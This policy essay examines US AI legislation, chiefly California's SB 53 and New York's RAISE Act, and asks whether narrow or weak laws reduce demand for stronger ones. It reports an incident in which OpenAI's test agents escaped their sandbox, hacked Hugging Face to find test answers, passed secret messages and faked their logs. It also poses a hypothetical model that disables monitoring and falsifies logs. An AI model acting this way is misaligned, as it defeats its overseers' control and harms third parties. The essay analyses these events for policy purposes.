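Other states acted on chatbots before California did. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It also requires a suicide protocol and a reminder every three hours, but the state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Utah regulated mental-health chatbots in 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional, and Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026.

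Totals of AI bills exaggerate this activity. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 measures adopted in 38 states, but its list includes resolutions, study committees and rules for the government's own use of AI. Counts of chatbot bills have the same problem, since one tally may include only companion apps and another any bill that mentions a chatbot. A legislature may also be considering several versions of the same proposal at once. The number of enacted laws that impose a duty on somebody is a better measure.

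The broad bills give clearer evidence of what legislators will accept. In 2024 Colorado passed a general law against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, but in 2025 it postponed the date the law would take effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Connecticut's failed two years in a row. Texas passed a general AI law in 2025, but only after its sponsor replaced most of the duties on private companies with bans on a few deliberate abuses. Meanwhile, bills on deepfakes and chatbots passed with hardly any opposition.

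Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, years before anyone proposed a broad law like Colorado's, so legislators did not turn to narrow laws only after giving up on broad ones. Narrow laws continued to pass while most of the broad bills failed.

### Are these laws gestures?

Several facts support the view that these laws are gestures. No senator objected to the Take It Down Act, and some of the companies it regulates endorsed it. The one person convicted under it would have gone to prison anyway. The agency that enforces it against platforms lost funding and planned to cut staff as that work began. SB 243 requires several things that the largest companies were already doing. Both laws also let legislators appear with grieving or humiliated families and say they had acted.

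Supporters reply that the harms are real, the victims are identifiable, and a law is easier to enforce when it does only one thing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, defended the Take It Down Act as narrowly tailored to close gaps in state and federal law. A narrow law is also easier to defend in court, and Minnesota's broader one may prove harder to defend. Enforcement is also easier because the victim of a deepfake usually knows about it and has good reason to complain.

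The supporters have the stronger argument on duties that anyone can check, such as a platform's duty to remove an image within 48 hours or an app's duty to remind a 14-year-old to take a break after three hours. A law on a specific subject is easier to pass, and specific duties also make it easier to enforce. The supporters' argument is weaker for SB 243's suicide protocol, which is as narrow as the other duties but hard to measure.

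Neither law stops a company from offering the product that causes the harm. A "nudify" service can keep operating if it removes pictures when asked, and a companion app can keep a child talking for three hours before it has to suggest a break. Musk's company X endorsed the federal law on removing images, but his company xAI went to court to stop Minnesota from banning the tools that make them.

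## California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers

Deepfakes and companion chatbots had harmed people before legislators acted. Two states have also passed laws to prevent AI disasters that have not happened yet, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Both are frontier AI laws, which place safety or disclosure duties on developers of the most capable models.

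A law on a serious subject can still be symbolic. SB 53 had its first major test in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an evaluation at OpenAI and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A state official later told legislators that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack.

### What developers have to do

Both laws cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" developer, one that took in more than $500 million the year before, counting affiliated companies. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

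- publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then follow it;
- publish a report on each new model it releases, with a summary of its risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
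- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework.

A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

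SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. An employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, and can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal.

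In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the bill placed broad duties on companies "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The main differences are in reporting and enforcement, as the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows:

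| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
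| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can officials add reporting duties? | No | Yes, by making rules |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King calls the stakes in New York "modest".

New York's office will charge large developers for its running costs, so it should not depend on spare public money, as the city department responsible for the hiring law did. California's arrangements are less clear. In August 2025 the state's Justice Department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). But that estimate was for a version of the bill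 in which companies reported incidents to the attorney general. The legislature later had them report to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The governor proposed a budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for that office in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget Committee, but those totals cover everything from earthquake safety to federal grants, so it is hard to tell from them how many people can assess a report on a misbehaving AI model.

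### The duties in the vetoed bill

SB 53 is a weaker version of SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the earlier bill's main duties, most of which the later bill omits.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training a model | Publish one and follow it |
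| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No release | Release allowed, with a summary of the risk assessment |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, regardless of whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Edelman's complaint about symbolic laws is similar, but Newsom was criticizing a stronger bill than the one he signed a year later. The law he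 signed also covers only the most expensive models.

SB 53 also lost provisions before it passed. The July 2025 version would have required independent audits from 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million for the worst violations. By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce, the industry group TechNet and others still opposed the bill, and the state senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The opposition suggests that at least some businesses expected the law to burden them, either immediately or once a later legislature built on it.

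### An incident, and a weak plan

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that an unreleased model switched off part of the monitoring system while doing ordinary programming work for the company, then falsified the system's logs to hide this. The engineers conclude that the model could use the same method to carry out a devastating cyberattack unnoticed.

The company has until 16 March to report the incident to California and, if the model operates partly in New York, until 4 March to report it there. Each report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public will not see either report, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California's emergency office must review its copy and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

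Neither law requires the company to stop using the model, fix the fault or let an inspector in. Its next steps depend on its own framework. For example, a developer might have promised to suspend any model that tampers with monitoring until an outside expert has examined it. If it kept the model running without that examination, it would break its framework and the attorney general could sue. A developer that had promised only that senior managers would consider an appropriate response would comply if they considered one and then decided to change nothing.

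Even a developer with a vague plan must address ten subjects in its framework, including how it responds to incidents and manages models that get around oversight, and it cannot claim to do more than it does. But the law sets no minimum standard for how developers address these subjects. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this "a very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the bill.

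The penalties therefore give lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises, much as New York City's hiring law gives employers a reason not to publish a bad audit. SB 53 also lets a company weaken a strict promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came near certain dangers.

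### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It kept the models in a "sandbox", an isolated system with no direct route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

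*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: a death or injury after someone gains access to a model's internal parameters, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

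The remaining category does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the agents' conduct was deception, since the agents might simply have been using every available means to finish their task. They found the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties.

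The law excludes only tests designed to produce deception. KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception stronger than it looked at the hearing, but doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. The company that had the incident initially decides whether it meets the definition.

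The emergency office says that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable general rule, but it fits this case poorly, because the legislature listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns in the law's opening findings, and this attack involved both. The statute has a strongly worded preamble followed by much weaker clauses, a pattern Edelman would have recognised.

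New York's original act might have covered the attack. Its reportable incidents included a critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, well before July. The amendments replaced its definition of a reportable incident with California's and postponed the start to 2027.

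Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thinks compulsory audits and further safety duties could have helped to prevent such losses of control. An auditor might have noticed the weak point in the sandbox or might have missed it, as OpenAI did. The lack of compulsory audits more clearly limited what outsiders could learn afterwards. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been adequate. An auditor with a legal mandate might not have had to accept such terms.

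### The enforcement record

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 has become public in the law's first 11 months. The number of incident reports is unknown because the reports are confidential and the emergency office's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

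In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). If the Midas Project was right, this was the kind of broken promise that SB 53 makes punishable. But a case might be hard to win, because a prosecutor would have to prove the meaning of an unclear sentence that the company itself wrote.

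On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, relying on laws older than SB 53. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Neither that page nor the paragraphs that introduce the state's case cite SB 53.

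Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. These accusations are close to what SB 53 prohibits, namely misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework. The suit does not depend on a breach of SB 53, but the state could perhaps use one to support its claim later, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

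The remedies probably explain much of the choice. Except in whistleblower cases, SB 53 provides only for penalties. Under the general laws, Bonta is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger, and for OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company had misled.

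In the state's investigation, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

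No court has ruled on any of this. A company spokesperson said the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other authorities are also using general law:

- A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, followed with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General (2026)).
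- Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. That suit is based on negligence and on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in October 2026. Its inquiries rest on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices.

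Federal prosecutors made a similar choice when they kept using racketeering law instead of FOSTA. But a deception claim under a general law depends on what a company told people, so a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue.

### Did the laws only write down what companies already did?

Critics of SB 53 can quote one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which told legislators that the law's demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". According to the statute, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. If so, most of them could comply without changing their conduct much.

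Defenders reply that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, but now risks a penalty if it breaks a promise in its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026 after deciding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The pause is weak evidence for the law, because OpenAI had safety thresholds before SB 53 and had just suffered a public embarrassment. But a developer that reaches a threshold without public scrutiny may be more tempted to carry on, and SB 53 gives its safety staff a legal argument and somewhere to complain. The law also binds companies that had been publishing less than the leading developers.

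Defenders also argue that disclosure gives legislators the facts they need for a better law. The definition of an incident is a serious obstacle to this, because it could leave the emergency office with no reports to pass on. The regular summaries of risks from internal use look more promising, because they don't depend on an accident and they concern unreleased models like the one that helped to attack Hugging Face. But SB 53 expressly allows the office to share only incident reports with the legislature, and has no such provision for the summaries. New York's office will be able to share both.

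So far, other states have done more to copy California's law than to learn from it. Illinois has passed a similar act, SB 315, and Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Companies that operate in all three states have only one definition to learn, but under that definition an attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported in each.

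Wiener still calls SB 53 a strong law, though he says the work isn't finished. In September he and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked the state to strengthen it.

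Newsom's office answers critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, on which models and developers the law should cover. The required recommendations don't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take up that problem itself. New York's new office can require additional reports by rule from the day its law takes effect.

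## Does a weak law reduce the demand for a strong one?

California's legislators are more likely to strengthen SB 53 if they are under pressure to do so, and critics of weak laws fear that passing one reduces that pressure.

A weak law could take the place of a stronger one in three ways. Voters may hear that a law has passed and stop worrying, as Edelman thought the customers of regulated utilities did. Legislators may use up their time and political capital on the weak law and then move on to another subject. Or they may agree to pass a narrow law on the condition that no broader one follows.

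### Experiments on reassurance

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023), a law professor at Boston University, warned a Senate subcommittee considering AI laws that "half-measures" on their own could give lawmakers a false sense of security and persuade the public that new AI systems were little cause for concern. He used the term for transparency rules, bias mitigation, ethical principles and giving individuals more choices. He supported all of these, but he also wanted Congress to add duties of loyalty and care and to ban the most dangerous systems.

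New York City's bias audits and SB 53's published frameworks are half-measures in this sense. Hartzog did not measure whether such rules reassure people, but research on climate policy has, and it provides the best measurements.

In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise "nudges" (ways of steering people's choices without forcing them), complained that critics cited only an opinion article for the idea that nudges displace stronger policies. George Loewenstein had co-written that article. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this lack of evidence prompted them to run six experiments.

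In the simplest, 201 people decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half of them could only accept or reject the tax. The rest could also introduce a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and they were free to choose both measures. Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was available too. The later experiments varied the choice:

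| Participants | Support for the tax when it came alone or first | Support when the nudge was also available or came first | Is the fall statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 people, repeating the first experiment | 72% | 63% | Not quite |
| 399 people who read more about what the tax would cost them | 46% | 38% | No |
| About 400 others who read about those costs | 45% | 26% | Yes |
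| About 400 people offered a nudge on retirement saving instead | 44% | 44% | No fall |
| 409 people asked about one measure and then the other | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, asked in the same way | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 379 people, asked in the same way | 70% | 60% | Not quite |

More than half of the policy school's graduates had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so experience does not seem to protect people from the effect. The effect also appeared in retirement policy, where support for expanding the tax that funds Social Security, the state pension, was 18 percentage points lower among people who had first considered a nudge towards saving.

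The most relevant result for AI laws is that a nudge about pensions did not change support for a carbon tax. The weak measure reduced demand for the strong one only when both dealt with the same problem, so the effect was not simply a reluctance to adopt two policies at once. A law on deepfakes should therefore reduce demand for a law on frontier developers only among people who think of "AI" as a single problem.

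Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions far less. In the last experiment, the researchers told some people that the nudge would make only a small difference. Of these people, 72% supported the tax, about the same share as when people considered the tax first. Telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked just as well. Neither message made the nudge less popular. This suggests that campaigners can back a weak measure without losing support for a strong one if they say plainly how little the weak one does.

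*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) examines promises that companies make voluntarily. These are closer to the AI case, where the leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If this holds for AI, the safety pact that Wiener and other state legislators asked companies to agree on in September 2026 is the kind of promise most likely to weaken demand for a law.

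*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the results of other research on company promises as contradictory. In one study, action by a whole industry reduced support for strict rules such as a complete ban on certain insecticides, but in another, commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation. Perhaps one firm's promise shows people that the problem is real and that its competitors are doing nothing about it.

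Survey experiments on international climate pledges give more direct evidence of the effect of a weak public standard. When a country had promised little, people found modest policies acceptable and supported ambitious ones less. Promising too much also backfired, because people then rated an ambitious policy lower if it fell short of the target.

All these studies measured opinions shortly after people read about a policy. Nobody followed voters for years after a real law passed, long enough that some might have noticed it wasn't working. A law may also reassure people more than a nudge or a company's promise does, because it has the state's authority.

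No published experiment seems to have tested this effect with AI laws, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could ask three groups whether AI developers should face compulsory audits. The first group would read a description of SB 53 beforehand, the second would read that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the third would read nothing. Comparing their answers would show whether the law reassures people and whether learning about its limits undoes that.

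### When false reassurance is useful

The legal scholar Amitai Aviram argues that reassuring people can be a good reason to pass a law, even one with little direct effect. He calls this the "legal placebo effect". The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Legal expert says laws often follow when public's fears exceed reality* gives his main example. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans greatly overestimated the risk of a hijacking. They would not have believed a politician who told them so, but tighter airport screening convinced them that flying had become safer, and they started flying again. Aviram thinks this benefited society even if the screening stopped few hijackers.

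The same kind of reassurance does harm when people underestimate a risk. Drivers tend to think too little about accidents, so politicians who boast about new rules on air bags may encourage them to drive recklessly or go without seat belts. A parent who believes that California has made companion chatbots safe may likewise pay less attention to how their child uses one.

*Punishment as Placebo* (2025) applies the idea to criminal justice and asks whether harsh punishment might have some value in making Americans feel better about crime even if it does not reduce crime. Victim-named laws may bring similar comfort, but some also impose long sentences, which are a heavy burden to impose for comfort alone.

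Aviram's defence is hard to apply to frontier AI. Accident records show how dangerous flying is, so we can judge whether people fear it too much. There is no comparable record to settle experts' enormous disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A reassured traveller also benefits from flying, whereas a member of the public can do little to avoid a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI model except press for regulation, and reassurance would weaken that pressure.

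Aviram also notes that a law can have the opposite effect and alarm people about a risk they had not considered. He compares it to finding a piece of glass while walking barefoot in the yard. Picking it up should make you feel safer, but you wonder how much more there is. Hearings on chatbots and teenage suicide could easily have this effect on parents who had never heard of companion apps.

### What Congress did after FOSTA

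If weak laws use up legislators' time and credit, Congress should have lost interest in regulating websites after it passed FOSTA. It did not amend Section 230 again in the next seven years. A Senate committee three times approved the EARN IT Act, which would have removed some of websites' immunity over child sexual abuse material, but the full Senate never voted on it. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

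Congress did pass smaller measures, including a 2024 law that widened platforms' duty to report child exploitation, and the Take It Down Act in 2025. Still, someone who believes weak laws substitute for strong ones could say that FOSTA let members claim they had dealt with websites and then leave Section 230 alone.

The same record fits other explanations at least as well. Many Republicans thought that platforms removed too much and many Democrats thought they removed too little, so the two parties wanted opposite changes to the same law. Technology companies lobbied against most of the bills. Opponents of new bills could also point to what had happened to sex workers under FOSTA. If that argument worked, FOSTA held back later laws by making regulation look dangerous rather than by making people feel that the problem was solved.

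Inaction is also normal for Congress. It had barely touched Section 230 in the 22 years before FOSTA, and it has failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, for which FOSTA can hardly be the reason. Showing that FOSTA reduced later activity requires knowing how much Congress would have done without it. Members introduced far more bills on Section 230 after 2018 than before, although most of the new interest had other causes, such as arguments about elections and political speech online.

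Individual legislators' later actions are better evidence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of the two lead sponsors of the Senate bill that was combined with FOSTA, went on to co-sponsor both the EARN IT Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. Scott Wiener has continued to work on AI safety since SB 53 passed. Mayhew's theory suggests why. A member can take the same popular position repeatedly, so a successful vote may be a reason to look for another like it.

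Legislative time is scarcer than credit, but a narrow bill that nobody opposes takes little time. The Take It Down Act, for example, passed the Senate without a recorded vote. Competition for time should be stronger in state legislatures, many of which meet for only a few months a year. They seem to have given much of their attention to chatbots. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, including at least a dozen that became law.

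*The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026) describes three states that moved from broad AI laws or bills to narrower ones. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with one that requires targeted disclosure instead of burdensome audits. Utah cut back its general disclosure rules and turned to nine bills on subjects such as medical advice from chatbots and AI-generated defamation. In Connecticut, a broad bill died in 2025 when the governor threatened to veto it, and a narrower one passed easily the next year.

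The broad laws faced legal or political obstacles before legislators turned to narrow ones, although these cases look like substitution. A federal court had suspended Colorado's broad law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department had joined the case against it. Connecticut's governor would have blocked the broad bill even without a narrow one to sign. The narrow laws were what legislators could still pass. They did not start the retreat from broad laws, but they may have made it easier by letting members tell constituents that they had acted.

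### The argument about 1,200 bills

By the count Sonnenfeld and colleagues use in their *Fortune* essay, state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150. These numbers could be read as evidence that legislators are passing narrow laws without an agreed standard for which AI risks matter most.

In their essay, Sonnenfeld and colleagues object instead that policymakers have no "shared test" of whether a bill is good policy, and they expect such a test to eliminate many bills as unnecessary. The first step is to replace "AI" in the bill with "technology" or "software" and ask whether existing law would already deal with the harm. If it would, they say, an attorney general should publish guidance on how that law applies, as Connecticut's did in February 2026, and the legislature need not act.

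If existing law leaves a gap, legislators should compare the reduction in harm and any gain in national security with the effects on innovation and competition. A bill that survives this comparison then has to pass four more tests:

- It must bind whoever is able to prevent the harm.
- The harm must not simply move elsewhere, for example to freely downloadable models.
- Legislators must be able to revise the rules as the technology changes.
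- The agency responsible must have the skill to enforce them.

Marcus says in *US AI policy is a clumsy mess* that the aim was to get legislators to ask the right questions in the right order, more than to support any particular bill.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues recommend narrow state laws on AI-generated sexual images of children, election deepfakes and companion chatbots for minors, as long as existing law leaves a real gap. They want the federal government to deal with frontier models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Their essay offers no evidence that the narrow bills have made frontier rules harder to pass.

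The test also leaves a lot to judgement. The essay says that new state bills on automated hiring often duplicate federal discrimination law, but it also lists discriminatory hiring software among the harms that clearly deserve a new law. It gives SB 53 a partial pass and faults the law for regulating developers when, in the essay's view, catastrophic harm arises mainly after a model is in use. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The developer was the obvious party to regulate in that case because nobody else was using the models.

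### Trading child safety for a bar on state laws

A deal between legislators can block a stronger law even if voters are still worried and sponsors keep pushing for it. The most important proposals here come from the White House and some members of Congress, who want federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. At the end of June he agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. The compromise would shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on subjects such as children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's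 name, voice or likeness.

To be exempt, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company might have argued that any expensive child-safety rule did. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

Under the compromise, a state that took the money could have kept some narrow laws but would have had to give up enforcing broader ones. California's chatbot law might have qualified for the exemption, but SB 53, which the legislature passed that September, would not have.

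Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill in December 2025, but Congress left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that did not keep to a "minimally burdensome" standard. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone.

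The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. It asked for federal rules to protect children who use AI services, including tools for parents and measures against sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them apply general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. Such a law would probably override SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, since both regulate developers. That same month, Blackburn circulated a draft bill that also combined child-safety duties with preemption of some state AI laws.

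Supporters of preemption argue that a company offers the same model in every state and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules, which small companies find hardest to afford. They also regard the most dangerous capabilities as a national security matter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that state bills and foreign rules for frontier developers already share much, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments, and suggests that they could be a blueprint for a federal law. If Congress copied SB 53's duties into such a law, the country would lose little at first, and the duties would also apply in the other states.

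Opponents reply that Congress might override the state laws without replacing them. Sonnenfeld and colleagues argue that broad preemption would sacrifice real protections, such as laws on AI-generated child abuse images, for an "illusion" of uniformity. They might accept narrower preemption if a federal minimum protected people as well as the state laws it displaced.

That condition is the right test for a child-safety bargain. Rules for companion chatbots may be well worth having, but they do nothing about a developer that loses control of a model. A package that combined them with a ban on state frontier AI laws would trade protection against one danger for protection against another. Legislators would also find it as awkward to vote against as FOSTA was.

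The 99 to 1 vote suggests that this pressure has limits, at least when the protection offered looks unreliable. Blackburn was the kind of legislator the exemptions were meant to satisfy, and she rejected them. There is clear evidence that politicians have tried to make this trade, but SB 53 is still in force and states have continued to pass AI laws.

A smaller version of the trade did succeed in California, where SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Few cities were likely to try, so companies probably gained little from this.

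### Weak laws that led to stronger ones

The Civil Rights Act of 1957, the first federal civil rights law since 1875, is a standard example of a weak law that did not prevent a strong one. Supporters had wanted the attorney general to be able to sue over many kinds of discrimination, including segregated schools. To avoid a prolonged filibuster by Southern senators, the Senate limited that power to cases of interference with voting. It also gave officials who defied a court the right to a jury trial in some cases. Southern juries were almost entirely white and rarely convicted white officials.

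Civil rights supporters disagreed about whether to accept the result. The baseball player Jackie Robinson telegraphed the White House that he would rather wait longer for a meaningful bill than accept a partial one. Others thought any law would break the South's hold on the Senate and make the next one easier to pass.

Congress passed another fairly weak act in 1960, then the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests and let federal officials register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens who were registered rose from about 7% before it passed to about 60% two years later.

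The 1957 Act helped create demand for a stronger law. It created the Commission on Civil Rights, which held hearings and documented how officials kept Black citizens from voting, and a Civil Rights Division in the Justice Department, whose lawyers found that suing one county at a time was far too slow. Their experience became an argument for the 1965 Act. But the movement's protests, and Southern authorities' violent response to them, did far more to create that demand. People living under segregation could also see every day that the 1957 Act had not ended it, so the Act was unlikely to reassure them.

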